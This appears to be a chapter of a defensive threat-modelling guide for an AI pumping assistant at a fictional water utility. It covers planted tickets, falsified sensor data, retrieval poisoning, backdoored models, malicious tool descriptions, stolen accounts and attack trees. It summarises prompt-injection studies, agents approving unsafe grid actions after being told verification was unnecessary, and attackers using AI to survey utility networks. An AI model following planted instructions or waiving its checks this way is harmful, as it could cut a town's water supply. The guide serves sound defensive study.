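Eastmere's reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres, and its low limit is 1,500. The analyst supposes that a false schedule cuts the inflow to 200 cubic metres an hour. For a steady demand,

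hours to the low limit = (water in the reservoir − low limit) ÷ (demand − inflow).

If the reservoir starts full and demand is 500 cubic metres an hour, the level reaches the limit in 4,500 ÷ 300 = 15 hours. At a demand of 900 it takes 4,500 ÷ 700, or about 6.4 hours.

An operator's shift lasts eight hours and the assistant prepares a new schedule for each shift, so the two results require different attacks. At the higher demand, one corrupted schedule is enough if the operator accepts it. At the lower demand, the reservoir still holds 3,600 cubic metres when the shift ends, and a correct schedule for the next shift would refill it, so the attacker would need to corrupt two schedules in a row, perhaps with text that remains in the ticket store and turns up in every search.

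Real demand varies during the day. Suppose the false schedule begins at ten in the evening, and demand stays at 500 until six in the morning and then climbs to 900. The night operator hands over a reservoir that is 60% full, which may not worry anyone. If the morning schedule is also false, the level reaches the limit three hours later.

The analyst treats the town's supply as lost from that point and sets the outcome at 40,000 people without water for 12 hours, which allows time to restart the pumps, refill the mains and flush them. The analyst puts the utility's loss at 600,000 euros, or 15 euros a person, for tankers, bottled water, overtime and compensation. These figures are illustrative, but they should still be consistent with each other. A demand of 500 cubic metres an hour equals 300 litres a day for each resident, which is plausible for a town with businesses and leaking pipes.

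### Scoring the severity

The loss in euros is only one part of the severity. The analyst rates each kind of harm separately, using thresholds that the utility agreed on before anyone looked at the scenario.

| What to judge | Eastmere's estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | No direct injuries expected, but the hospital needs tankers and residents may have to boil water afterwards | Medium |
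| Environment | No release of chemicals | None |
| Supply | 40,000 people, the whole town | High |
| Duration | 12 hours | Medium |
| Spread to other sites | One utility, unless others use the same assistant | Low |
| Equipment | Pumps and pipes undamaged | None |
| Cost | 600,000 euros, which Eastmere can absorb | Low |
| Manual operation | Possible from the SCADA screen, once operators know that the schedule is false | Limits the duration |

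The table includes the need to boil water because an outage can become a health problem. The FBI and EPA warn that untreated groundwater can seep into pipes that have lost pressure, and CISA (2026) reported that the July attacks led to boil-water notices. The harm to people could therefore outlast the 12 hours.

Survey figures offer a rough check on the twelve-hour duration. In a Honeywell survey of 603 critical infrastructure leaders, the respondents' most significant incidents averaged 16.2 hours of downtime, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall, but does it know about the elevator?* (2026). Twelve hours is close to that, but an average can include some much longer incidents. Hoffman reports for SANS that almost 20% of incidents in its 2025 survey took more than a month to remediate. Service can return before remediation ends, so this doesn't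 mean a month without water. Still, Eastmere's engineers might hesitate to restart the pumps if they couldn't tell whether someone had tampered with the schedule, the sensor or the PLC.

Borrowed cost figures are less useful, and Eastmere would do better to price its own tankers. A Palo Alto Networks survey of large operators reported that unplanned downtime cost a mean of $288,563 an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). Twelve hours at that rate would cost about $3.5 million, several times Eastmere's estimate, but a town's waterworks loses much less income in an hour than a refinery.

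Spread matters because suppliers often set up many sites in the same way. Turan (2026) reported in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* that one coordinated attack in July affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. If an integrator has installed the same assistant at 20 utilities and they all receive the same vendor bulletins, one doctored bulletin could affect several of them. Each outage might then last longer, since a utility that would normally lend Eastmere its tankers would need them itself.

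CCE combines such ratings into one score. Freeman and colleagues' example uses six criteria, each rated 0, 1, 3 or 5 for none, low, medium or high. The team multiplies each rating by a weight from 1 to 3, adds the results, and divides by the highest possible total. Freeman and colleagues apply this method to an accident at a new power plant, where a power interruption knocked out the control system and neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started. The steam turbine ran down without lubrication, which cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income.

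| Criterion | Rating | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Duration | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Breadth of the attack | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **38 of 70, or 54%** |

The 54% is a position on a scale of severity and says nothing about how often such an event would happen.

In a weighted sum, low scores on most criteria can also offset a very severe score on one. With these weights, an event that killed several people but did no other damage would score 10 points out of 70, or 14%, far below the turbine. INL presents the weights as an example for each organisation to adjust, but even the maximum weight in its usual range for safety would raise the score to only 20%. The simplest remedy is a rule that any event with a credible risk of death goes to the top of the list, whatever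 its total score.

Missing information can also distort the score. INL lets a team drop a criterion it can't judge, but warns that this makes the score less valid. Dropping the breadth of the attack would lower the turbine's score only from 54% to 53%, while dropping the duration would lower it to 42%.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation is the entry in the severity table that people are most likely to fill in too optimistically. In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central SCADA or a distributed control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure*, 2026). A smaller group of security leaders answered a related question about a complete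 compromise of their office IT. All expected to keep running, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls.

The groups were asked different questions, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure overconfidence. But the leaders' exercises give little support to their answers. Only 58% of the leaders said that plant managers and frontline engineers and operators, who would turn the valves, had to take part. Sixty-eight percent of respondents also said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk.

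Eastmere's position is easier than the one in the survey, because a false schedule leaves SCADA working. The operator can ignore the assistant and choose the pumps himself, as he did before Eastmere bought it. The analyst should find out when he last did so, and whether the operators hired since then have ever planned a shift's pumping. A timed exercise on a quiet day would test their ability better than an interview. Manual skill helps only once someone realises that the schedule is wrong, so it can shorten the outage but can't be relied on to prevent it.

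### When a simulation is worth the trouble

The reservoir formula treats the whole town as a single outlet. A hydraulic simulation calculates the pressure and flow in every main from the pumps, pipe sizes, ground levels and changing demand. It could show that houses on a hill lose pressure hours before the reservoir reaches its limit, or that the hospital keeps its supply throughout. Either result could change the rating for harm to people, and the first would also shorten the estimated time available to respond.

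For a power grid, the equivalent is a power-flow study, which calculates the voltages and the flow on each line for a given pattern of generation and demand. Freeman and colleagues point out that an attack on one transmission line unbalances flows across the network. Suppose two identical parallel lines are each rated at 100 megawatts and carrying 60. If bad advice leads an operator to disconnect one, the other has to carry 120 megawatts and is overloaded. If they were carrying 45 megawatts each, the remaining line would carry 90 and nobody would lose power. A severity table with a single row for "line disconnected" would give both cases the same rating.

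A standard power-flow study describes the grid after it has settled, so it can miss harm caused by the speed of a change. The SANS report on AI threats warns of changes faster than the process can absorb, which could trigger an unplanned shutdown even if every value is within its limits. The engineer needs a dynamic simulation to model such changes.

A table is enough when no likely simulation result would change the rating or the choice of safeguard. If an outage affecting 40,000 people is already in the top band for supply, it would waste an engineer's week to simulate whether the true number is 38,000 or 41,000. A table may also be less misleading if the utility's records of its pipes and valves are out of date, since a simulation would turn the same errors into pressures that look precise. A good simulator is also useful later, when the analyst tests the assistant itself.

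### Impossible disasters and slow harms

Teams that assume an all-powerful attacker sometimes write outcomes that the plant can't produce. For example, a false schedule can't empty Eastmere's reservoir in an hour. The worst it can do is stop every pump, and a full reservoir would then take five hours to reach the limit at a demand of 900. Nor would the water go stale if the assistant kept the reservoir full, except perhaps in any corners that mix badly, because all the town's water passes through the reservoir and the contents turn over about every 12 hours at a demand of 500.

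The analyst has to be sure that a limit is physical before ruling out an outcome. If the pumps can't generate enough pressure to burst the mains, no pumping schedule will burst them. If they can, and only a PLC setting prevents it, the outcome stays on the list because an attacker might change the setting.

The opposite mistake is to overlook harms that develop too slowly to set off an alarm. A pump schedule can keep the reservoir within its normal range and still cause harm. One that starts and stops the pumps more often than necessary wears out the motors over months, and the repair crew may blame the motors' age. Another could run the pumps when electricity is most expensive.

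A slow harm can also make a later, sudden one worse. Suppose each false schedule leaves the reservoir just 100 cubic metres lower. With three shifts a day, a full reservoir would be down to 3,000 cubic metres after ten days, still twice the low limit. If a power cut then stopped the pumps while demand was 500 cubic metres an hour, the reservoir would reach the low limit in three hours instead of nine. An analyst can catch this by writing a second version of each outcome in which every reading stays within its alarm limits, then working out the plant's condition a month later.

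## Identifying attackers and the ways in

Eastmere's analyst wants to prevent the reservoir from running low because an operator enters a false pumping schedule. The analyst next works out who might want that to happen and how they could get false material to the assistant. Doing both together makes sense because a weakness matters only if somebody with a reason to use it can reach it.

### Describing an attacker

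The analyst records each attacker's aim, access, knowledge of the process, resources and patience, because words like "hacker" and "insider" are too vague to support an estimate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar scheme of position, knowledge, goal and persistence, but its knowledge entry is about the AI system. For a plant, the analyst also needs to record what the attacker knows about the pumps and pipes.

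| Attacker | Aim | Access at the start | Knowledge of the process | Resources | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Ransom or attention | Email, web forms, exposed equipment | Whatever is public | Cheap tools, commercial AI models | Days, then an easier target |
| Insider | Revenge or money | A working account, perhaps a seat in the control room | Detailed and current | Few beyond the job itself | Weeks, waiting for a good night |
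| Compromised supplier | That of whoever broke in | Bulletins, updates, remote support | Good on the product, patchy on the site | Those of whoever broke in | Until the next update goes out |
| State group | The ability to cut supply in a crisis | None, then whatever it gains | Built up by long study | Specialists, money, test equipment | Months or years |

These entries are assumptions about Eastmere, and another utility's would differ. The rows also overlap. A compromised supplier is usually an honest company whose systems an outsider or a state group has taken over, so the analyst has to pair that row with the row for that attacker. The former contractor in the specimen scenario has an insider's knowledge and a working account but can no longer walk into the control room, so it is better to fill in the columns for him than to choose a row for him.

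Indirect prompt injection requires little access, but attackers differ in whether they can see the result. Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, describe an outsider who can alter text sent through a public access point and knows roughly what the model is for, but never sees its answer and so can't tell whether the text worked. An Eastmere insider can ask the assistant about the pumps and reword the text until the answer changes, so the same weakness is more dangerous when an insider exploits it.

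An attacker who knows the process can do more harm. If an outsider gets the assistant to recommend running no pumps at all, the operator will probably reject the schedule. Someone who knows that the two large pumps are due for service can write a ticket that the operator will believe. Outsiders may know more than a utility expects. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) points out that a language model can combine vendor manuals, job adverts and procurement notices into a profile of a plant before any intrusion, and that this profile may be more accurate than the defender's own. It also describes generated phishing messages that target people by imitating support tickets, firmware notices and engineering handovers, the same kinds of document that Eastmere's assistant reads.

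### Attackers who already use AI

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of attackers' current skill and interest. In both, the attackers used AI as a tool, so neither case is evidence of how easily an attacker could deceive a plant's own assistant.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. An unknown intruder broke into the business network, then used Anthropic's Claude to survey it. Claude identified a server linking the plant's systems to the business network as important, though it had been given no industrial background, and prepared lists of likely passwords. The automated password guessing failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the OT network. The main attack script ran to 17,000 lines but relied on publicly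 known techniques. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the associated accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

The second case concerns Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and write controller memory. The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and exploit default or weak credentials. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They name no group in their account of the activity. In *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine considers a link to the suspected Iranian attacks on US water systems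 likely, but that is the outlet's own inference.

Eastmere's analyst should therefore raise the outsider's ratings for knowledge and resources. The Monterrey intruder had no apparent OT experience, yet had a promising route towards the plant within hours of entering the business network. Dragos adds that the models made the work faster but added no new industrial capabilities, which is a reason not to treat every outsider as a state group.

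An attacker has the most reason to deceive the assistant when they can reach the ticket store but not the controller. More attackers will be in this position as utilities take their controllers off the internet.

Neither Dragos nor the US agencies report a real attack on a generative AI component in a plant, and the academic studies cited here rely on experiments. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. If an operator enters a bad schedule from the assistant, the SCADA log shows an operator's mistake. Unless Eastmere also keeps the text the assistant retrieved, an investigator could easily conclude that the operator was at fault.

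### Six ways in

The analyst takes the sources and outputs from the data-flow diagram and sorts the possible ways in by the access they require.

| Way in | Access needed | Effect on the output | Sign a defender could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and tickets | Permission to write to something the component reads | It follows a planted instruction or repeats a false fact | Advice that depends on one recent document |
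| Falsified measurements | Control of a sensor, its connection or a supplier's data feed | Sensible advice for a situation that doesn't exist | Disagreement with an independent instrument |
| Poisoned training or retrieval data | Permission to change the training set or search index | Wrong answers on chosen subjects, for every user | An index entry that doesn't match its source file |
| Altered model | Control of the model's files or of the supplier | Normal answers until a trigger appears | A changed file, or new answers to fixed test questions |
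| Compromised tools and connectors | Control of a tool, its description or its server | Unsuitable tool calls or false results | A changed description, or calls the question didn't need |
| Stolen accounts | Somebody's password or open session | Whatever that person could cause | Odd hours, unfamiliar machines, changes without a work order |

An attack can use several of these ways in. For example, Eastmere's former contractor could steal a colleague's account and use it to write a ticket. The analyst would record both the account and the ticket.

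### Documents and tickets

*AgentSys* (2026) gives three reasons text planted in a document can do more harm than text typed by a malicious user. An innocent person can trigger it with an ordinary request, the agent may have powerful tools, and the attacker can plant the same text in many places without contacting any agent directly. At Eastmere, that person would be an operator asking for the evening's schedule.

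The most direct industrial evidence comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026), which tested five language models on turning source documents into structured industrial records. The six tasks included writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, classifying chemical hazards, and checking suppliers' offers. The researchers put malicious instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and a program searched each output for telltale text. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded.

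| What the planted text asked for | Success rate, lowest to highest task | Success rate against Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a true fact with a false one | 74–97% | 45% |
| Leave something out | 27–78% | 5% |
| Break the required format | 61–71% | 1% |
| Reveal confidential information | 61–71% | 2% |
| Ignore the original instructions | 36–58% | 0% |

The 65.1% is an average over five models. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet. A utility with a current commercial model should not base its plans on the average, and one that runs a small model on site to keep its data private should not rely on the Claude figure.

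The differences between the rows are more useful to Eastmere. False facts succeeded most often in every task, and GPT-4o accepted them every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such text resembles an ordinary request to correct an error, whereas an order to ignore earlier instructions is openly suspicious. In the maintenance task, false facts had their highest success rate, 97%, and omissions their lowest, 27%. On these results, a ticket that misreports the state of a pump deserves more attention than one that tries to suppress a warning.

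Instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those inside the document, which is where text from a contractor's ticket would appear. An attacker would normally need access to the assistant's software, perhaps through the integrator's account, to add text to the end of the prompt.

Claude Sonnet sometimes flagged the attack. In one procurement record, it identified a suspicious instruction to change the price and kept the real price. In another, it flagged a confidential reference number as out of place but leaked the number by printing it in the report. These warnings are useful to a defender, but somebody still has to read the whole output.

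The models wrote the study's source documents and the researchers then edited them, so real plant records might give different results. The design as described gives 4,500 attempts, not the 3,000 reported, and the paper calls its Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. The broad ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

In the older smart-grid study, Li and colleagues gave five models 423 news messages and asked which ones reported incidents at renewable energy sites. The models were right 89% to 94% of the time. When the researchers appended text telling the models to answer "no", all five missed every incident. Accuracy fell only to 52.2%, because "no" was the correct answer for that share of the messages. A utility that tracked only overall accuracy would see a mediocre classifier and not realize that it had stopped finding incidents.

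Li and colleagues also tested whether a user could extract the data behind a control-centre assistant that was supposed to give only summaries. Every model refused a direct request in all 100 tests, but revealed the data in all 100 when the researchers reworded the request. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, are now out of date, but the test suggests that a patient insider could use such an assistant to study the facility before planting anything malicious.

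### Falsified measurements

An attacker can falsify the numbers the assistant receives instead of tampering with its documents. To do this, the attacker must control a sensor, its connection or a supplier's data feed, which may not be hard. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) note in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that many connected industrial devices arrive with default passwords, and that operators often delay updates because installing them can mean stopping production.

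*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested the effect of false measurements on a simulated power grid with 26 solar installations. Their owners ask to export more power, and the operator has to refuse if the extra power would push the voltage above its limit. In a common design, a language-model agent proposes the decision and a separate program, the gate, checks it against a simulated copy of the grid. Both rely on the same measurements, so if those are false, the agent proposes an unsafe action and the gate approves it.

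The simulated attacker controlled the data that the solar installations reported through their suppliers' cloud services. Grid software normally detects bad data by looking for readings that contradict one another, but there were few other readings to compare with these. The attacker could therefore shift the estimated voltage with small changes. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent. The gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3% without an attack. Asking the same installations for fresh readings hardly helped, because the attacker falsified those too.

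Xia then had the gate read customers' smart meters, which the attacker did not control, and apply the test

meter reading + predicted rise in voltage ≤ voltage limit.

Combined with a small trial change to the grid, this cut unsafe approvals to 3.1%, but the gate also rejected 22% of safe requests. All the safe requests in the test were within 1% of the limit, so the gate should reject fewer on an ordinary day. Attackers who knew the design at first got 87% of unsafe requests through by misreporting the installations' output, which made the predicted rise too small. After Xia based the prediction on the operator's own settings, they still got 20% through.

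The language-model agents were harder to fool than the ordinary gate. Xia gave Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 access to the smart meters, and they usually checked the meters without being told to. False data alone led to no violations in 174 unsafe requests. When Xia added a note saying that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests and Sonnet one, out of 87. These few approvals came from combining the false data with the note, so an analyst who considers each way in separately would miss them. Longer attacks may be more effective. In NRT-Bench, which Xia cites, attackers conversing over many turns caused language-model crews to lose critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room.

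The agents could check the false data only because they had a second source. Eastmere's assistant has one reservoir level sensor, which it reads through the historian. The analyst could add a check using the flow meters. If they show 500 cubic metres an hour leaving the reservoir and 200 entering, the reservoir should be losing 300 cubic metres an hour, so a steady level reading means something is wrong. This check can expose a falsified level sensor, but an attacker who controls the historian could change all three readings to agree.

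Honest mistakes in the grid's records also led to violations. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the three circuits that carry the power), the unaided agents caused violations in five of 69 unsafe requests. As Xia points out, an accidental change to a setting looks the same as a malicious one. An Eastmere engineer who finds a wrong pump rating in the records should correct it immediately and find out later whether it was deliberate.

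### Training data, models, tools and accounts

Poisoned retrieval data can look much like a planted ticket, but the attacker may change the search index and leave the original files untouched. An engineer who opens the ticket on screen would then see the correct text, while the assistant retrieves the altered version. Rebuilding the index from the originals removes the change if the originals are clean. Eastmere's shift summaries make this harder, because an error copied from one summary to the next soon appears in several records that seem independent.

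Poisoned training data takes longer to work and is harder to remove. If the integrator fine-tunes a model on ten years of maintenance reports, an attacker who can add reports during that period may affect the model's answers long after losing access. A utility can keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and put them to the model after every retraining. This test will reveal a general decline, but it could easily miss a change that affects one pump under one condition.

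The same limitation applies to an altered model that misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears. Eastmere's model runs in a supplier's cloud, so an attacker would have to break into the supplier's systems or take over an account that can select a different model. At a plant that runs its own local model, the risk is that the downloaded file has been altered. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, can confirm that the file matches the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's version was clean. Because the signs of tampering are so weak, Eastmere learns more by asking where the model came from than by watching how it behaves.

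A data-flow diagram can easily miss the weakness that tool descriptions create. Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool comes with a written description for the model to read. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who put instructions in those descriptions, and provides 32 test cases in six risk categories. The descriptions therefore belong on the list of things the component reads, next to tickets and bulletins. A utility can store the approved wording and block the tool if the wording changes.

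Stolen accounts are the most familiar way in, and Eastmere's security team already watches for them. The analyst's job is to find the accounts that could affect the assistant, including some that look unimportant, such as a contractor's login that can only submit tickets. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners may not realise how exposed their controllers are when integrators have remote access. Eastmere may likewise not realise how exposed its search index is through the integrator who maintains it.

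The agencies list a configuration change with no matching work order as one sign of an attack on a PLC. This sign is less reliable if the attacker can write work orders, because they can create a false one to match the change. Eastmere would need to confirm the work with the person named on the work order.

### Mapping a case across the threat catalogues

Threat catalogues help the analyst check for omissions. Five of them are relevant here, and each divides the ground differently.

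- **STRIDE**, which Microsoft engineers devised, lists six kinds of threat to apply to each part of a data-flow diagram: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.
- **NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning** sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.
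- **The OWASP lists**, from a non-profit organisation for software security, rank ten leading risks for language-model applications and another ten for agents.
- **MITRE ATLAS** catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives model poisoning and evasion attacks as examples.
- **MITRE ATT&CK for ICS** does the same for industrial systems. Its tactics include impairing process control and inhibiting response functions, as *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) notes.

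STRIDE is the easiest to start with, because the analyst can go through the diagram arrow by arrow. But it is too general to suggest specific attacks on a language model. Its "tampering" category, for example, covers both a false ticket and a cut cable. NIST's taxonomy is good for defining an attack precisely. The OWASP lists are short enough to use in a meeting with an integrator.

Security testers often combine the two MITRE catalogues. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) maps attacks to both ATLAS and ATT&CK whenever possible. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for the surrounding steps, such as stealing a password. The review's examples come from the version of ATT&CK for business networks. Eastmere's analyst also needs the industrial version, because the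 attack being modelled there ends at a reservoir.

Suppose the former contractor uses his old account to file a ticket reporting that both large pumps are out for repair. In the ticket, he also instructs the assistant to plan around them.

| Step | STRIDE | AI catalogues | ATT&CK for ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| He files the ticket | Tampering | Indirect prompt injection | At most, misuse of a valid account |
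| The assistant proposes one small pump | Tampering, by extension | A loss of integrity in the output | No close match |
| The operator believes it and enters the schedule | No close match | OWASP's agent list includes misuse of people's trust in agents | Manipulation of view is the nearest |
| The reservoir runs low and the town loses water | Denial of service | At most, a general entry for outside harm | Loss of availability |

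The AI catalogues best cover the steps at the top of the table, and the industrial catalogue best covers those at the bottom. Neither fully covers the step in between, where the operator turns advice into a command. The OWASP entry covers the operator's misplaced trust but not the effect on the pumps. In ATT&CK for ICS, manipulation of view is meant for attackers who falsify what operators see of the process, and here the SCADA screen is correct. Its entry for unauthorised commands doesn't fit either, because an authorised operator sends this command from the right console and every value is within its limits.

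Searching ATT&CK for "AI" doesn't fill the gap. The entry that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA use for the Siemens activity describes attackers who obtain AI for their own use, so an analyst could mark it as covered without having considered any attacks on Eastmere's assistant.

The gap also affects detection. According to *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping*, process data usually show the effects of an attack rather than the attacker's action. In this case, the plant's data would show a falling reservoir and a legitimate command, but the ticket that caused both would be in the business network, which the people monitoring the plant may never check.

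The analyst can use catalogue entries for the outer steps but has to write the middle one from knowledge of the control room, including what the operator believes and where he could check it. At Eastmere, the operator can check the pumps' real status on his SCADA screen.

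## Building attack trees and ranking the paths

Eastmere's analyst now has one outcome to prevent, the low reservoir, and six ways in. Scenarios written out separately would repeat each other, because many pass through the same ticket store and all end with the same operator. An attack tree puts them in one diagram, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it branching below. If the analyst also attaches each safeguard to the steps it hinders, the diagram becomes an attack-defence tree.

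Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, built three of these trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools such as translators. The attackers' goals were to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records, and cut off access to the records. The method suits Eastmere because one path can combine an ordinary break-in with prompt injection, and because the analyst can use it before anyone has a full list of the system's software flaws. The healthcare assistant doesn't control pumps, however, so Eastmere's analyst has to add the physical end of the path.

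### How the steps combine

Three kinds of node join the steps in a tree:

- **OR:** any one of the steps below is enough. An attacker can take control of what reaches the healthcare assistant by stealing a clinician's login, for example, or by infecting the clinician's computer.
- **AND:** the attacker needs all the steps, in any order. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the example of an attack that requires both a model trained on patient records and open access to that model.
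- **Ordered AND:** the attacker needs all the steps, and in sequence. Nobody can inject text through a channel before gaining access to it.

The order of the steps matters to defenders because time may pass between them. A false ticket could sit in Eastmere's store for a week before an operator asks a question that retrieves it, and someone might find it before then.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also divide each path into preconditions, execution and impact. A precondition is something that must go wrong before the attack can start, such as the theft of an account. Execution is the attack itself, and impact is the harm at the top of the tree. Each path is therefore an ordered AND of a precondition and an execution step.

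Stronger login checks make the precondition harder to meet, prompt filters make the execution harder, and limits on what the assistant can retrieve reduce the impact. In the healthcare trees, a safeguard makes a step harder but doesn't remove it from the tree. This is a sensible default for prompt injection, since no filter stops every injection.

### Eastmere's tree

The goal at the top of the tree is for the reservoir to fall below its low limit and the town to lose its supply. The four steps under that goal have to happen in order.

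1. **Precondition:** the attacker can write to something the assistant reads. Either of two accounts is enough.
   - A: an account that can file maintenance tickets.
   - B: a supplier's account for posting bulletins, which works only while the supplier has a release open.
   - *Safeguard:* Eastmere closes accounts when contracts end.
2. **Execution:** the assistant proposes too little pumping, because it either follows a planted instruction or repeats a false fact.
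   - *Safeguard:* the screen shows which documents the schedule depends on.
3. **Acceptance:** the operator enters the schedule.
   - *Safeguard:* the operator compares it with the pumps' status in SCADA.
4. **Duration:** the false schedule stays in force until the reservoir reaches its limit.
   - *Safeguard:* an alarm on the reservoir level works without the assistant.

The healthcare trees have no equivalent of the last two steps, because in those trees a successful execution step leads straight to the goal. At Eastmere, the last two steps include most of the protection layers, so a tree that stopped at the false schedule would make the plant look more fragile than it is.

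The duration step also depends on the town's demand for water. When demand is low, the attacker needs two false schedules in a row, so the analyst draws a second version of the tree in which execution and acceptance each happen twice. The attacker can't change the demand, so the analyst puts it in the scenario description instead of making it a step. Nagaraja and Bahsi do the same with a data leak that is possible only if the model has memorised patient records.

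An AND node can model an attacker who expects the operator to notice the falling level. The attacker could plant one ticket listing the large pumps as out for repair and another listing the level sensor as reading low. Both have to be in the store before the operator asks, but they can be planted in either order. The second ticket adds a step the attacker must get right, but it weakens the operator's check.

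An attacker who takes over the integrator's administrator account could change the assistant's standing instructions directly, without planting any text. This path is a separate branch of the tree that joins the others at the acceptance step.

All these nodes describe classes of attack, such as "an account that can file tickets", rather than a particular account or software flaw. The healthcare trees use the same level of detail. A tree at this level stays valid when Eastmere changes its ticket software, and it is less useful to an attacker who gets a copy. The analyst can stop dividing a node once dividing it further would not change which safeguard applies or how hard the step is.

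### Attack graphs, Bayesian networks and bow-ties

The analyst can draw an attack tree with only the data-flow diagram and a few hours with people who know the plant. Other diagrams can give the utility more information, but they require more data.

| Diagram | What it shows | Data it needs | What Eastmere has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-defence tree | Ways to reach one goal, with safeguards | The system map and expert judgement | All of it |
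| Attack graph | How an intruder can move from machine to machine | Each machine's software, known flaws and network rules | Good records for its own servers, none for the supplier's cloud |
| Bayesian network | How likely each event is, given the events that lead to it | A probability for every combination of causes | Almost nothing on the assistant |
| Bow-tie | The causes and consequences of one central event, with the barriers on each side | A list of causes, consequences and barriers | Most of it, from the hazard study |

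Nagaraja and Bahsi chose attack trees over attack graphs because the configuration data needed for a graph often doesn't exist until late in development or after installation. Alfagham ran into a similar shortage in the doctoral thesis *Attack Scenario Generator for Industrial Control System* (2025). Part of the thesis's tool builds a graph by matching the state of a system with the conditions that each attack technique requires and the changes it makes. A researcher who tried this part on attacks that inject false data into a signal reported no results, because nobody had recorded those conditions for each technique.

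A Bayesian network needs a probability for every combination of an event's causes, so the number of probabilities grows quickly. An event with three possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 probabilities, and one with five causes needs 32. Whether Eastmere's operator accepts a false schedule might depend on how plausible it looks, how busy he is and whether he has the pump status on screen, and the utility has measured none of these eight cases. However, a Bayesian network handles shared causes well. It can show that one faulty level sensor would mislead both the assistant and the operator, which an attack tree tends to hide by drawing the two checks on separate branches.

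A bow-tie diagram is easier to fill in than an attack tree, and Cusimano uses it to present the results of cyber hazard reviews. It suits meetings with managers because everyone can see how many barriers remain on each line, but it shows less about the order of an attacker's steps.

Eastmere can easily combine the attack tree with a bow-tie diagram by using the tree as the left side and the low reservoir as the central event. An attack graph of the assistant's server might be worth the effort later, because the IT staff already have the data. A Bayesian network should wait until tests have supplied some of its probabilities, because its results would otherwise look more precise than the guesses behind them.

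### Scoring a path

The tree shows which paths exist, but the analyst still has to decide which to examine first. Nagaraja and Bahsi rank theirs with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. They take the part of it that measures exploitability, or how easy an attack step is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

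| Factor | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special timing or conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether someone else has to act | Not needed 0.85, needed 0.62 |

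For each step in the healthcare trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar flaw in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities and used its ratings. If several flaws fitted, they chose the one with the highest exploitability. If none did, as happens with attacks specific to language models, they adapted the closest match and recorded their reasons.

Eastmere's analyst rates the steps from their descriptions. The ticket account, A, works over the network, needs no special timing, requires ordinary user privileges and doesn't depend on anyone else:

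E(A) = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

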